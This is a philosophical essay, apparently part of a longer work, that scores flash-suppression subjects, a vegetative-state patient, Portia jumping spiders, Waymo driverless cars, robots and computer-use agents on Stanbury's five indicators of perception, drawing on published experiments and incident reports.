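In continuous flash suppression, one eye sees a still image while the other sees a patchwork of bright colours that changes about ten times a second. Researchers call the patchwork a Mondrian, after the painter. Most people report seeing only the Mondrian for anywhere from a few seconds to three minutes.

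The experiment on sexual preferences that Block cites against Phillips used this technique. In 2006, Yi Jiang and colleagues showed one eye a nude on one side of a central point and scrambled fragments of nudes on the other side. The second eye saw a Mondrian on each side. A striped patch then appeared briefly, and volunteers said which way it tilted. People judge tilt more accurately where they are paying attention, so the researchers could use the volunteers' accuracy to tell whether the hidden nude had attracted or repelled their attention.

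Male nudes usually repelled the attention of the ten heterosexual men. Nudes of both sexes attracted the attention of the ten heterosexual women or had no effect on it, and gay men resembled the women. The researchers excluded anyone who noticed a difference between the two sides. When the remaining volunteers had to choose between the sides, they did no better than chance (a *d*′ of zero). Stanbury therefore considers it beyond reasonable doubt that they were unconscious of the nudes. He doesn't concede this for blindsight or DF.

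Stanbury also thinks that these cases clearly fail his test, since people who cannot make even a simple forced choice can hardly use the content flexibly or in pursuit of a goal. But the experiment's design nearly guarantees this failure. Volunteers count as unconscious only if they fail the forced choice, but they must pass it to meet Stanbury's indicators for flexibility and goal-direction. We can therefore learn little from the result about whether unconscious content in general can be available for intentional coordination.

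Veto is an exception, because it doesn't require volunteers to report anything about the image. Stanbury says that a volunteer who wanted to stop the nudes from attracting or repelling their gaze would be unable to. Researchers could test this by paying volunteers to keep their attention evenly divided and checking whether the nudes still affected their judgements of tilt. If payment abolished the effect, as it reduced failures to exclude words, the response would look less like a reflex.

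Other experiments measure how long an image takes to break through the suppression. Eunice Yang, David Zald and Randolph Blake found in 2007 that people noticed hidden fearful faces sooner than neutral or happy ones. This may be because fearful faces are easier to see once they start to become visible, as a brightly coloured object is easier to spot than a dull one. The result therefore doesn't show that something in the brain recognised the fear before the person saw the face.

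To rule this out, researchers usually added a control in which pictures gradually appeared to both eyes without suppression. If one kind of picture had an advantage only under suppression, they attributed it to unconscious processing. In 2011, Timo Stein, Martin Hebart and Philipp Sterzer found a flaw in this reasoning. People could predict roughly when a picture would appear in the control trials, but the timing varied a great deal under suppression. When Stein and colleagues mixed the two kinds of trial, the pictures that broke through suppression sooner were also easier to detect in the control. In Phillips and Block, Block admits that this makes the controls in the study he had cited inadequate.

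He still defends a 2011 experiment by Liad Mudrik and colleagues, in which strange scenes, such as a basketball game with a watermelon for a ball, became visible sooner than normal ones. The researchers had matched the pictures for several simple visual features. Phillips replies that matched pictures can still differ in how easily people consciously detect them.

Researchers have also looked for aftereffects. Seeing a clearly female face, for example, can change how people classify an ambiguous face shown next. According to Phillips, faces hidden by flash suppression produce no such aftereffect for gender or race, and hardly any for facial expression. He concludes that suppression seems to abolish this kind of high-level categorisation. Block points to brain scans that show weak activity specific to categories such as faces, and says that weak categorisation is enough for his argument. This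 disagreement matters less for Jiang's experiment, because both agree that even a response to simple features could belong to the individual.

Several of these studies share a statistical problem. Researchers often test everyone's awareness and exclude those who seem to have seen something. But awareness tests are imprecise, so some people who saw a little will score at chance through bad luck and stay in the sample. Phillips raises this objection to an experiment on hidden expressions. Block brings up a similar case, a 2012 study by Asael Sklar and colleagues in which people pronounced a digit, such as 2, more quickly after a hidden sum with that answer, such as 9 − 3 − 4. He doubts that the objection applies there, partly because people who did worse on the awareness test showed a larger effect.

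Their debate dates from 2016, so it cannot show whether these effects have held up in more recent experiments. In 2020, Stanbury still considered it an open question whether images that break through suppression show unconscious perception. Jiang's experiment avoids that difficulty because it does not depend on when an image becomes visible. But it excluded people who noticed a difference, and its main groups were small.

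### Acting without moving

People with locked-in syndrome can presumably decide what to do with what they see and hear, but they can't carry it out. DF has the opposite problem, since her limbs work but she can't use the shapes of things to decide what to do. Stanbury counts locked-in patients as perceivers and adds that they can often still move their eyes on purpose.

Someone who could not move even their eyes would have no behaviour to score. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues found a way to look for action in such a person. They scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, meaning she seemed awake but showed no sign of awareness. They asked her to imagine playing tennis at some times and walking through the rooms of her home at others. Activity increased in the supplementary motor area, which is involved in planning movement, when they mentioned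 tennis, and in areas involved in navigation when they mentioned her home. Her responses were indistinguishable from those of 34 healthy volunteers.

Owen and colleagues concluded that the patient had clearly acted intentionally and was conscious "beyond any doubt". Stanbury thinks this goes too far, because cognition doesn't guarantee consciousness. But he agrees that she was probably perceiving, since she seems to have used the content of what she heard to decide what to imagine. Owen later called such responses "brain acts", and Stanbury accepts that intentional coordination can be entirely mental.

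Drayson questions whether an experiment like this can distinguish a mental act from something that merely happened in the patient's brain. Perhaps the word "tennis" is enough to set off activity in motor areas, whatever the person intends. If so, the patient could score zero on every indicator. Someone who accepted Owen's interpretation could reasonably defend 4 points for each, a total of 20, because she responded appropriately to different instructions but the experiment didn't test her power of veto or whether she could prompt herself. The range of 0 to 20 is even wider than DF's.

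An exclusion task could help show whether the patient is using what she hears or the word "tennis" is triggering her brain activity automatically. Researchers might tell her that "tennis" now means she should imagine her home, or imagine nothing. If activity in her motor areas still increased, the word would probably be triggering it. If her brain activity followed the new rule, and changed again when the researchers reversed the rule, it would be much harder to deny that she was using what she heard.

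Counting mental acts as actions also makes it harder to dismiss the flash suppression results. If imagining a game of tennis can be an action, so can turning one's attention to one side of a screen. Stanbury therefore can't reject Jiang's volunteers just because they did nothing with their bodies. He has to show that they couldn't control how the hidden nudes moved their attention, and his only support for that is an imagined volunteer who tries to resist.

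## Whether jumping spiders pass

Stanbury's three human cases fail his test, but he thinks some jumping spiders pass. They can look at their prey from a distance, lose sight of it and still take the right detour to reach it. He uses these spiders to argue that we can recognise perception without first deciding whether an animal is conscious. His argument requires the spiders to satisfy his indicators, but the experiments support some of his five verdicts on them much better than others.

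### Eyes and hunting

Jumping spiders have four pairs of eyes. Three pairs specialise in detecting motion. When they detect something moving, the spider turns its whole body so that the fourth pair, the large forward-facing principal eyes, can examine it. According to *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes* (Tarsitano and Jackson, 1997), the principal eyes let a jumping spider identify a motionless mate, rival or predator from up to 30 body lengths away, which is about 27 centimetres for a spider 9 millimetres long. Jumping spiders can therefore start hunting while still some way from their prey, often among stems and leaves where there is no straight path to it.

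Most jumping spiders probably eat mainly insects. *Portia*, a genus of 17 named species found in Africa, Asia and Australia, prefers other spiders and often invades their webs to catch them. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes how *Portia* plucks the silk with its legs and palps (the short limbs beside its mouth), sometimes imitating a trapped insect. It repeats a signal if the web's owner responds in a useful way, and otherwise tries another. Its methods may be so adaptable because its prey can also eat it. Its brain would fit on a pinhead. Nobody has counted the neurons, but estimates for much larger spiders are only in the tens of thousands.

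Stanbury quotes field observations from Wilcox and Jackson's *Cognitive Abilities of Araneophagic Jumping Spiders* (1998). When hunting a web-building spider on a tree trunk, *Portia* typically walked towards the web, stopped, looked around and went off in a different direction, often to where it could no longer see the web. Later it came out on the vegetation above, lowered itself on its own silk line without touching the web, and swung in to attack. Some of these detours were over a metre long and took more than an hour.

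Wilcox and Jackson found it hard to avoid concluding that *Portia* makes plans in its head. But a spider that wandered through the vegetation and attacked whenever it happened to come out above a web would sometimes take the same path as one that planned. To tell planning from wandering, researchers need to know how often *Portia* goes the right way when a wrong way is also available.

### Choosing a route before losing sight of the prey

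*Jumping spiders make predatory detours requiring movement away from prey* (Tarsitano and Jackson, 1994) provided the first controlled evidence that jumping spiders can complete detours that begin by moving away from the prey. In a 1997 experiment, Tarsitano and Jackson gave *Portia fimbriata* a choice of two routes. The spider started on top of a cylinder 25 centimetres high, from which it could see two dishes, each hanging from the end of a bent metal rod. The lure, a dead spider, dangled on a human hair above one of the dishes, and a hidden magnetic coil jiggled it until *Portia* turned towards it. To reach the lure, *Portia* had to climb down, walk across the base and climb the correct rod. It couldn't see the lure again until it was well along the route.

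The researchers tested each spider only once, chose the dish for the lure at random and wiped the apparatus with acetone to remove scent trails. They used six layouts and put the lure at either end of each, making 12 set-ups. In some, the correct rod stood on the opposite side of the cylinder from the lure, and in others *Portia* had to walk past the wrong rod first. Spiders that chose a rod usually chose the correct one, and the preference was statistically significant in five of the six layouts.

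Many of the 624 spiders chose neither rod, and most of those wandered around the base before walking off. Difficult set-ups seemed to increase the number of spiders that made no choice rather than the number that chose wrongly. Tarsitano and Jackson suggest that *Portia* attempts a detour only when it can make out the correct route with enough confidence.

National Geographic (2016) reports that it was hard to show the same ability in other species because they ignored the walkways that *Portia* used. This is poor evidence that they cannot plan a route, since they may just have had no reason to use a walkway. *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson, 2016) reports tests of 15 species, all from Spartaeinae, the subfamily that includes *Portia*. These spiders avoid water, and they had to take a walkway to reach the prey without getting wet.

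Each spider started on a tower with a view of two boxes. This was the only tower, although Stanbury describes two distant ones, one with food. One box held lures made from four dead spiders, and the other held four pieces of leaf of a similar size. After the spider climbed down, the researchers removed the lures so that it could not find its way by seeing or smelling them. The spider then had to walk away from the boxes to reach the walkways, and sometimes had to pass the wrong walkway first. No spider had seen the apparatus before, and each had only one trial.

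All 15 species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one. Cross and colleagues report combined totals of 251 correct choices and 15 incorrect ones, a success rate of about 94%. They refer to the spiders only as *Portia*, so it is unclear whether the totals include the other genera, and we can't tell from combined totals whether some species did better than others. But guessing can't explain the success rate. Even if all 15 mistakes were random guesses, only about 15 correct choices would have been lucky guesses, leaving about 236 unexplained.

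*Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (Cross and Jackson, 2019) reports a test of whether *Portia africana* takes a detour only when it has to. Young spiders on a tower could see a box containing either prey or pieces of dead leaf. A winding walkway always led to the box, and in some trials a causeway also ran straight across the water. A wall hid the contents of the box once the spider left the tower. The spider could also leave the apparatus by a low wall on the opposite side.

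| What the spider saw | Went straight ahead | Started along the walkway | Left by the low wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prey, with a causeway | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey, no causeway | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaves, with a causeway | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaves, no causeway | 4 | 0 | 21 |

The spiders evidently used two pieces of visual information. None started along the walkway after seeing leaves, and those that saw prey mostly took it only when there was no causeway. This is harder to explain as a fixed response to prey than the earlier choice between two routes was.

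The result is less impressive for individual spiders. With no causeway, 38 of the spiders that saw prey started along the walkway, but 22 went to the edge of the water. Leaving out the spiders that used the low wall, we would expect this split if only 16 had planned the detour and the other 44 had chosen at random. *Portia* is also worse at finishing a route than at choosing one. Only 12 of the 38 reached the end of the walkway within 45 minutes without doubling back. Similarly, in 1997, 35% of the spiders that chose the correct rod gave up before reaching the dish.

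### Memory for prey and learning from mistakes

Cross and colleagues also describe two experiments in which prey changed while *Portia africana* could not see it. In the first, the spider faced a lure for 30 seconds before a shutter hid the lure for 90 seconds. When the shutter rose, fewer spiders attacked if the lure was now a different species or colour. Turning the same kind of lure to a new angle had no detectable effect. Because turning the lure changes its image in the eye, this result is also some evidence of perceptual constancy, although failing to find an effect doesn't prove there wasn't one.

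The second experiment changed the number of prey lures while the spider was climbing an opaque tower near the end of a detour. Spiders were less likely to finish the detour if one lure had become two, three or four, or if two had become three, four or six. They did not react significantly to a change between three and four, or between three and six. Cross and colleagues suggest that *Portia* distinguishes one, two and "many", and compares what it now sees with what it saw up to 21 minutes earlier.

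This is good evidence of memory, but it is less clear that the spiders used it to pursue a goal. They were deterred whether the number of prey had gone up or down. A spider that wants food has no obvious reason to turn back when it finds two prey where it expected one, unless the second prey spider makes the attack more dangerous. Perhaps any important change in the scene makes *Portia* hesitate.

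A third experiment tested whether spiders could learn from the consequences of their actions. Researchers put each spider on a small island in a tray of water. It could leave by swimming, or by leaping as far as it could and swimming the rest. For some spiders, the researchers used a plastic scoop to make waves that helped swimmers reach a surrounding ring of land and pushed leapers back. For the others, they helped leapers and pushed swimmers back. Seven species that try out different signals in other spiders' webs tended to repeat a method that had worked and switch if it had failed. Two related species that aren't known to hunt this way showed no evidence of solving the problem.

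The spiders that succeeded changed their behaviour after a single attempt, which a fixed response to water would not allow. A very simple rule of staying with what works and otherwise switching could produce the same result. But the spiders' behaviour would still depend on what an action achieved, and none of the detour experiments tested for that.

### How much a simpler mechanism can explain

*Portia* may choose its route without forming anything like a map. In 1979, D. E. Hill suggested that jumping spiders make detours by heading for "secondary goals", objects that bring them closer to the prey. Tarsitano and Jackson's spiders did more than head for such objects, because some had to walk directly away from the lure. The review *Scene analysis in the natural environment* takes such detours as evidence that *Portia* can analyse complex three-dimensional layouts.

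Before leaving the starting platform, however, *Portia* stands mostly in one place and points its principal eyes at one object after another. Later research found that it scans along connected features before choosing a route. This suggests a simpler method, in which the spider could start at the prey, follow the rod or walkway with its eyes to where it meets the ground, and then head for that spot. It would need to remember only where to go first, because once there it could climb whatever was in front of it.

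Tracing a path this way could explain why *Portia* chooses the correct rod even when it has to walk away from the lure or past the other rod. It would also explain why more spiders make no choice in difficult set-ups, since a spider that loses track of the rod has nothing to walk towards. It might explain the causeway results too, if *Portia* traces the most direct dry path between the prey and the tower.

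Tarsitano and Jackson looked for simple rules by comparing routes that ran clockwise or anticlockwise, towards or away from the lure, and past or not past the wrong rod, but none of these features predicted how many spiders would choose a route. This doesn't count against tracing, because a spider could trace any of these routes. Tarsitano and Jackson thought the next step was to study scanning. Cross and Jackson reject the idea that *Portia* makes up for its small brain with simple rules, because evidence of planning comes from several different tasks. This is a reasonable argument against one simple rule for everything *Portia* does, but it doesn't show how the spider solves any particular task.

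One finding from 1997 is hard to explain by tracing alone. Almost half the spiders that chose the wrong rod gave up at the top of its first vertical section, far more than did so on the correct rod. They couldn't see the lure from the top of either rod. If *Portia* had remembered only where to start, it should have continued equally often on both. It seems to have kept some information about where the lure was or how the correct route continued, although Tarsitano and Jackson say that nobody knows how it decided.

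If *Portia* traces the route with its eyes, that would not make the detour a reflex. People trace lines with their eyes to solve a maze on paper, and they still see the maze. Tracing would make the experiments weaker evidence of integration and flexibility, because the spider might be unable to do anything else with the information. They would still be evidence that it uses what it sees to control where it goes.

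The visual system can also do sophisticated processing before the question of control arises. *Seeing life in the teeming world* (De Agrò, Galpayage Dona and Vallortigara) describes experiments on another jumping spider, *Menemerus semilimbatus*. The researchers held each spider in place above a treadmill and showed it two clouds of dots, one moving like the joints of a walking animal and the other moving at random. The spiders turned more often towards the random dots. They also did so when the researchers scrambled the positions of the lifelike dots but kept their motion.

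In a later experiment, the researchers painted over all but one pair of eyes. Spiders with only the front pair of motion-detecting eyes uncovered preferred the lifelike dots instead, while those with only the rear pair uncovered showed no preference. De Agrò and colleagues suggest that the front pair feeds a low-level detector that registers only lifelike motion. On their account, when both pairs are working, the spider turns to inspect something that only the rear pair picks up because it is still unidentified.

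These experiments are good evidence that the spider's visual system can distinguish living from non-living motion. They are weaker evidence of integration, because the spider could combine signals from two pairs of eyes without combining them with its memories or goals. For example, it could turn automatically whenever the two signals disagreed.

De Agrò and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Bartos in which a crawling motion alone made *Yllenus arenarius* use its special method for hunting caterpillars. A spider with many such triggers could hunt each kind of prey differently without understanding any of them. *Portia occidentalis* also varies how it hunts spitting spiders, which spray sticky gum at attackers. A female spitting spider carrying eggs holds them in her jaws and has to let go of them before she can spit. *P. occidentalis* usually approaches such females head-on, but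 takes a detour to come up behind those without eggs. It could have inherited one response to females with eggs and another to females without them.

### From Stanbury's verdicts to a score

Stanbury judges all five indicators in the spiders' favour. We can score *Portia* with the same low-and-high procedure as DF. The score should cover only what it sees of its prey and the route, because an animal might use one sense much more flexibly than another.

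| Indicator | Stanbury's reason for a pass | Low–high |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | The sight of the prey stays combined with the goal of reaching it | 2–4 |
| Flexible behaviour | The spiders solve problems and respond to context | 2–4 |
| Goal-directed behaviour | They use what they saw to pursue food | 2–4 |
| Power of veto | They control when they go and which route they use | 0–4 |
| Self-prompting | In the field, they wait and then act without a prompt | 2–4 |
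| Total | | 8–20 |

On integration, Stanbury says the researchers couldn't trick the spiders into taking the decoy route. But fifteen spiders took the wrong walkway, and a spider tracing a path back from the prey would usually avoid it too. The spiders that gave up on the wrong rod, and those that reacted to a change in the prey, are better evidence because they seem to have compared what they saw with something they remembered. That could justify 4 points. Someone who thought tracing and a simple memory for prey explained everything could defend 2.

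*Portia* arguably earns 4 points on flexibility because it uses the sight of prey to choose between a direct path and a detour, and between approaching from the front and from behind. If each of these choices is an inherited response, 2 points would be fairer. The great variety of its web signals shouldn't count for much here, because *Portia* adjusts them to its prey's responses rather than to what it saw of the route.

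Goal-directed behaviour needs more direct evidence. The researchers had kept the spiders without food for 7 or 10 days, so we don't know whether a well-fed *Portia* would still take the detour. They also didn't test whether *Portia* knows that taking the walkway gets it to the prey. The spiders never took the walkway after seeing leaves, which shows that prey matters and is enough for 2 points. *Portia*'s ability to learn from its mistakes on the island makes 4 points defensible.

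Stanbury's verdict on the power of veto has the least support. He says the spiders aren't at the mercy of what they sense, but choosing a good route doesn't require holding back from a bad one, as Cross and Jackson point out. Dogs and cats in detour experiments typically try repeatedly to go straight to food behind a see-through barrier, so they have to overcome an impulse to go round it. *Portia* shows little sign of such an impulse, and Cross and Jackson think self-control has little to do with their results. The detour experiments on *Portia* therefore don't test this indicator, and every level of it remains possible.

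Stanbury rightly prefers the field observations as evidence of self-prompting, since nobody arranged or jiggled the prey in them. The laboratory evidence is mixed. *Portia* left the tower without any instruction, but when it acted depended partly on a daily rhythm, which is closer to a timer than to a decision. Only 5 of the 64 spiders that Tarsitano and Jackson tested between 11am and 3pm climbed either rod, probably because the species is less active then.

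The range of 8 to 20 includes scores on both sides of the pass mark of 16, so the result is undecided. Stanbury may well be right that *Portia* coordinates its behaviour intentionally, but the evidence he cites doesn't establish it on his own scale.

A single experiment could settle whether *Portia* passes by making it move away from prey to get it. Researchers could adapt the island test by showing the spider prey on one side. Waves would push the spider back if it set off towards the prey, but if it set off in the opposite direction, they would carry it across and it would get the prey. By moving the prey from side to side between trials, researchers could check that *Portia* was using the sight of the prey and not just repeating a direction that had worked. They could then reverse the rule to see whether the spider adapted.

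A spider that learned both rules would deserve 4 points for the power of veto and at least 4 for flexible and goal-directed behaviour. Its lowest total would rise from 8 to 16, just enough to pass. A spider that kept heading for the prey despite repeated failure would score 0 for veto and at most 2 for goal-directed behaviour, and its highest total would fall to 14.

Success would tell us more than failure. The chimpanzee Sheba failed a similar test when she kept pointing to the larger pile of sweets, although she evidently saw both piles. Before treating failure as evidence that *Portia* doesn't perceive, researchers would have to try an easier version, perhaps with more distant or less tempting prey.

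### Spiders that hunt in webs

If *Portia* passed, that would not show that spiders in general do. There are more than 6,000 species of jumping spider, and most research on *Portia*'s intelligence has studied only five of its 17 named species. Even populations of the same species can differ. In the island test, *Portia occidentalis* from a lowland rainforest were more inclined to use trial and error than those from a mountain pine forest, where there are fewer kinds of prey.

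Unlike most jumping spiders, black widows build webs and locate trapped prey by its vibrations. Sergi and Rodríguez (2025), in *A test for basic animal consciousness through distraction by inward-directed attention*, tested whether black widows could be so occupied with a memory that they failed to notice prey. When a web spider finds that its web doesn't match its memory, for example because it has lost a captured insect, it walks in circles and half-circles, tugging on the threads. They reasoned that a black widow searching like this is attending to its memory of the web, so if it ignores a struggling insect at the same time, something in its mind must be distracting it.

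The researchers let each spider build two webs, then returned some to their first web and others to their second. In some cases, the layout was very different from the web they had just left. The researchers then vibrated a cricket at the far end, and the spider attacked it in 66 of 87 trials. Some spiders went straight to the cricket, while others searched first, then eventually spread their front legs in a "listening posture" and approached. Sergi and Rodríguez conclude that black widows have basic consciousness, because they think only subjective experience can produce distraction by inward attention.

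That conclusion goes well beyond the results. If searching came from a mismatch between memory and web, larger mismatches should have produced more of it, but the researchers could not change how likely it was. They did check that neither disturbance nor how well fed the spiders were explained the searching. But a spider that is walking around and tugging on threads may find it harder to feel a cricket, or may have to finish one routine before starting another.

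Even if the spiders were attending to a memory, it wouldn't follow that they were conscious of it. Earl (2023), in *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, cites evidence that working memory (information an animal keeps active for immediate use) and attention can both be unconscious in humans. Earl therefore argues that we can't infer whether another species is conscious from the fact that it has working memory or attention.

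The experiment is more useful as evidence about perception, which depends on what black widows can do with the vibrations. They can use them to find a cricket and, if Sergi and Rodríguez are right about the searching, can also ignore them for a while and act on something they remember. That would be modest evidence of integration. But the experiment gave the spiders only one use for the vibrations, so it provides little evidence about flexibility. The delay would count as a veto only if the spider had a reason to wait.

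Spiders may also use their webs for tasks that we would otherwise attribute to memory. Japyassú and Laland (2017), in *Extended spider cognition*, propose that spiders offload part of their cognition onto their webs. A spider that can locate its prey by tugging on a thread has less need to remember where the prey is. This proposal cannot explain how *Portia* chose a walkway, because the apparatus contained no web. For a web-building spider, though, it raises the question of where the individual ends. If the web is part of the system that perceives, a researcher who took a black widow off its web to give it *Portia*'s detour task would be testing only part of that system.

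## Whether artificial systems pass

Stanbury thinks that driverless cars perceive, as jumping spiders do. In his view, the only relevant difference between Waymo's cars and Person A, the man running through a busy city, is that the man is almost certainly conscious and the cars almost certainly aren't. If he is right, the cars perceive without experiencing anything. That makes them more useful to his argument than spiders, whose consciousness is an open question.

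### Stanbury's case for driverless cars

Stanbury relies mainly on an article from 2011, when the cars were still a Google research project, and a paper from 2019. He goes through the indicators in turn:

- Integration: The car uses lasers to build a three-dimensional picture of the street and compares it with a stored map, which helps it tell a moving pedestrian from a stationary object.
- Flexible behaviour: If someone dashes into the road, the car can slow down gently, swerve or brake hard. At a large junction it follows the rules for giving way, but edges forward if aggressive drivers don't do the same.
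- Goal-directed behaviour: It adapts in these ways in order to reach its destination.
- Power of veto: It stops heading for its destination when it would otherwise hit a pedestrian.
- Self-prompting: It can take a new route when the old one is blocked.

He finds self-prompting the hardest to judge, because people programmed the car to behave as it does. He decides that the programming was the only prompt it needed and calls everything afterwards "hands-off". That can't be enough for a pass, since an automatic door also works without help once installed. The change of route is better evidence because it depends on where the car is trying to go.

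Braking for a pedestrian is also weaker evidence of a veto than Stanbury suggests. A lift door also stops what it was doing when it reopens for a late passenger. To decide whether the car is more like Person A or the lift door, we need to know how its sensor input leads it to brake.

### From sensors to driving

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which a sensor fusion encoder combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data over time and identifies nearby objects. A vision-language model, trained on images and text, interprets rare or complicated scenes. A "world decoder" uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car. A separate validation layer then checks the path.

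Waymo's sensor fusion encoder works faster than its vision-language model. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says that milliseconds matter when something appears from behind a parked car. The encoder handles such cases by breaking the scene into dozens of separate objects, while the vision-language model considers the scene as a whole. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), vision-language models are too slow to control the car in real time and don't have enough spatial awareness on their own.

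Waymo uses the example of a vehicle on fire to show what the slower part adds. The lanes past it may be clear, so a system that only detected obstacles would drive on. The vision-language model can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn around or take another route. This is close to what Stanbury means by integration, because the sight of the fire combines with general knowledge about fires and with the plan for the journey. However, Waymo uses the example to illustrate the design and doesn't report a test.

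The cars still use the stored map, which Waymo compares to a "mental memory" that helps when visibility is poor and lets the computer concentrate on whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. A slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui 2026) also lists the vehicle's history among the inputs. Given this evidence, a score below 4 for integration is hard to defend. A score of 6 requires that there be no reasonable doubt, and the cars' record in unusual situations leaves some doubt.

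### When the car asks for help

Waymo employs people who can advise its cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these staff don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. They answer questions that a car sends, and the car can reject their answers. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Only a specialist team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

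A car that asks for help is arguably prompting itself, since nobody tells it when to ask. But if it can't continue until someone answers, it resembles a system that can coordinate only after encouragement, which scores 2 points on Stanbury's scale.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 darkened traffic lights across the city and showed how much the cars depended on those answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, treating them as four-way stops. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

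In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) use a faulty traffic light to explain what they think most AI lacks. A system that has only watched traffic lights can predict that yellow will follow green, but has nothing else to guide it when the light breaks. The Waymo cars did have something else to guide them, although engineers had designed them to treat dark lights as four-way stops. That doesn't count heavily against them, because human drivers learn the same rule from a handbook. The delays are a better reason for doubt. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively, which suggests that the cars had previously treated each dark light as a separate problem.

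A fair range for the cars' self-prompting score is therefore 2 to 4, and either 0 or an unqualified 4 would be wrong.

### What the failures show

Another problem was that Waymo's robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses. In many US states, drivers must stop when a school bus has stopped with its lights flashing. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025. By then, officials in Texas had counted at least 19 illegal passes that school year. More incidents followed in January.

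In one incident, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Senator Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident as a reason to doubt the industry's claim that its cars ignore dangerous advice.

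The incident suggests that the car gave too much weight to what it was told and too little to what its own cameras could show, not that it failed to perceive the bus. The car stopped and asked about the right thing. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody would infer that their drivers couldn't see it.

Floods give more reason to doubt that the car has the power of veto. In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car slowed, then drove into a flooded section of road. According to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be impassable. The recall notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles. In these cases, the information affected the car's speed but didn't stop it from driving in. This almost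 exactly fits Stanbury's description of a score of 2 for veto, "mostly bypassed" with small signs of control.

A system can fail to stop an action in time and still have a veto. According to the NTSB, a car travelling at 17 miles per hour in Santa Monica braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. If there was too little time to stop, the collision does not show that the car lacks a veto. In the pointing experiment, people's hands followed a target that had just jumped, and that does not show that people lack one either.

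The best argument for 4 points is Waymo's validation layer, which, according to the company, checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. A critic could call this a built-in override. To test that objection, researchers could give the car a new, arbitrary rule about when to stop, then reverse the rule.

A car that handles city traffic for millions of miles deserves 4 points for flexible behaviour, but not 6, because it struggles with some unusual situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes another problem, driving at speed through construction zones on freeways.

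Goal-directed behaviour is harder to score. The car predicts what others will do and checks its own path for collisions, which looks like acting on expected consequences. But it learned to generate paths from recorded driving and from rewards in simulation, so some of its driving might be habit, like the lever pressing of the overtrained mice. A score of 2 to 4 allows for both possibilities. The car's total is then 14 to 20, so the result is undecided, although one step above the lowest total would be enough to pass.

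### Image classifiers and robots

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "tumour". It can't use the label for anything, has no goal to pursue and does nothing until someone gives it a picture, so it would score 0 on Stanbury's scale for flexible behaviour, goal-direction and self-prompting. It might score 2 for integration if we count what it learned in training as knowledge.

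Veto is hard to score for a classifier. The top level requires "no contradiction or bypassing", and a classifier has no intentions that could be contradicted or bypassed. Read literally, the scale could give it 4 points because it lacks the intentions that a veto protects. Even then, its total would be at most 6.

Rafiee and Sutton give a more general reason for the low score. They distinguish between a system's ability to evaluate its own behaviour and its having its own standards of success. They argue that systems trained on labelled examples lack both, because people supply the right answers and the means of comparing the system's outputs with them. A classifier also can't move to get a better look, as a jumping spider does when it turns its principal eyes towards something.

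Some robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Leading models succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Xueyang Zhou and colleagues changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions or the surroundings, and success rates fell as low as zero. Some models made the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and produced the same movements when the instruction was gibberish.

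This is similar to the outcome tests that psychologists use on animals. A robot that keeps reaching after its target has gone is acting out of habit, and one that ignores its instructions isn't combining them with what it sees. Models like these deserve at most 2 points each for integration, goal-direction, veto and self-prompting. Someone impressed by the range of standard tasks might give them 4 for flexible behaviour, bringing the total to at most 12. This score applies only to models that fail in these ways, since other robots may do better.

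### Agents that use a computer from screenshots

A language-model agent can operate a computer by receiving a screenshot, outputting where to click or what to type, and then receiving a new screenshot that shows the result. Researchers often test such agents on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as spreadsheets and web browsers. When Tianbao Xie and colleagues introduced it in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 73% of the tasks in a revised version of OSWorld.

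An agent that succeeds this often must use what is on the screen in many different ways, so 4 points for flexible behaviour seems fair. Rafiee and Sutton would question whether it is goal-directed, since they say that language models imitate human writing and can't evaluate their own outputs without an outside signal. Their argument is less convincing for an agent that sees the result of every click and can try again. Developers also train many of these models with rewards for completing tasks, which isn't imitation. I would give the agent 2 to 4 points for goal-directed behaviour, the same as the car.

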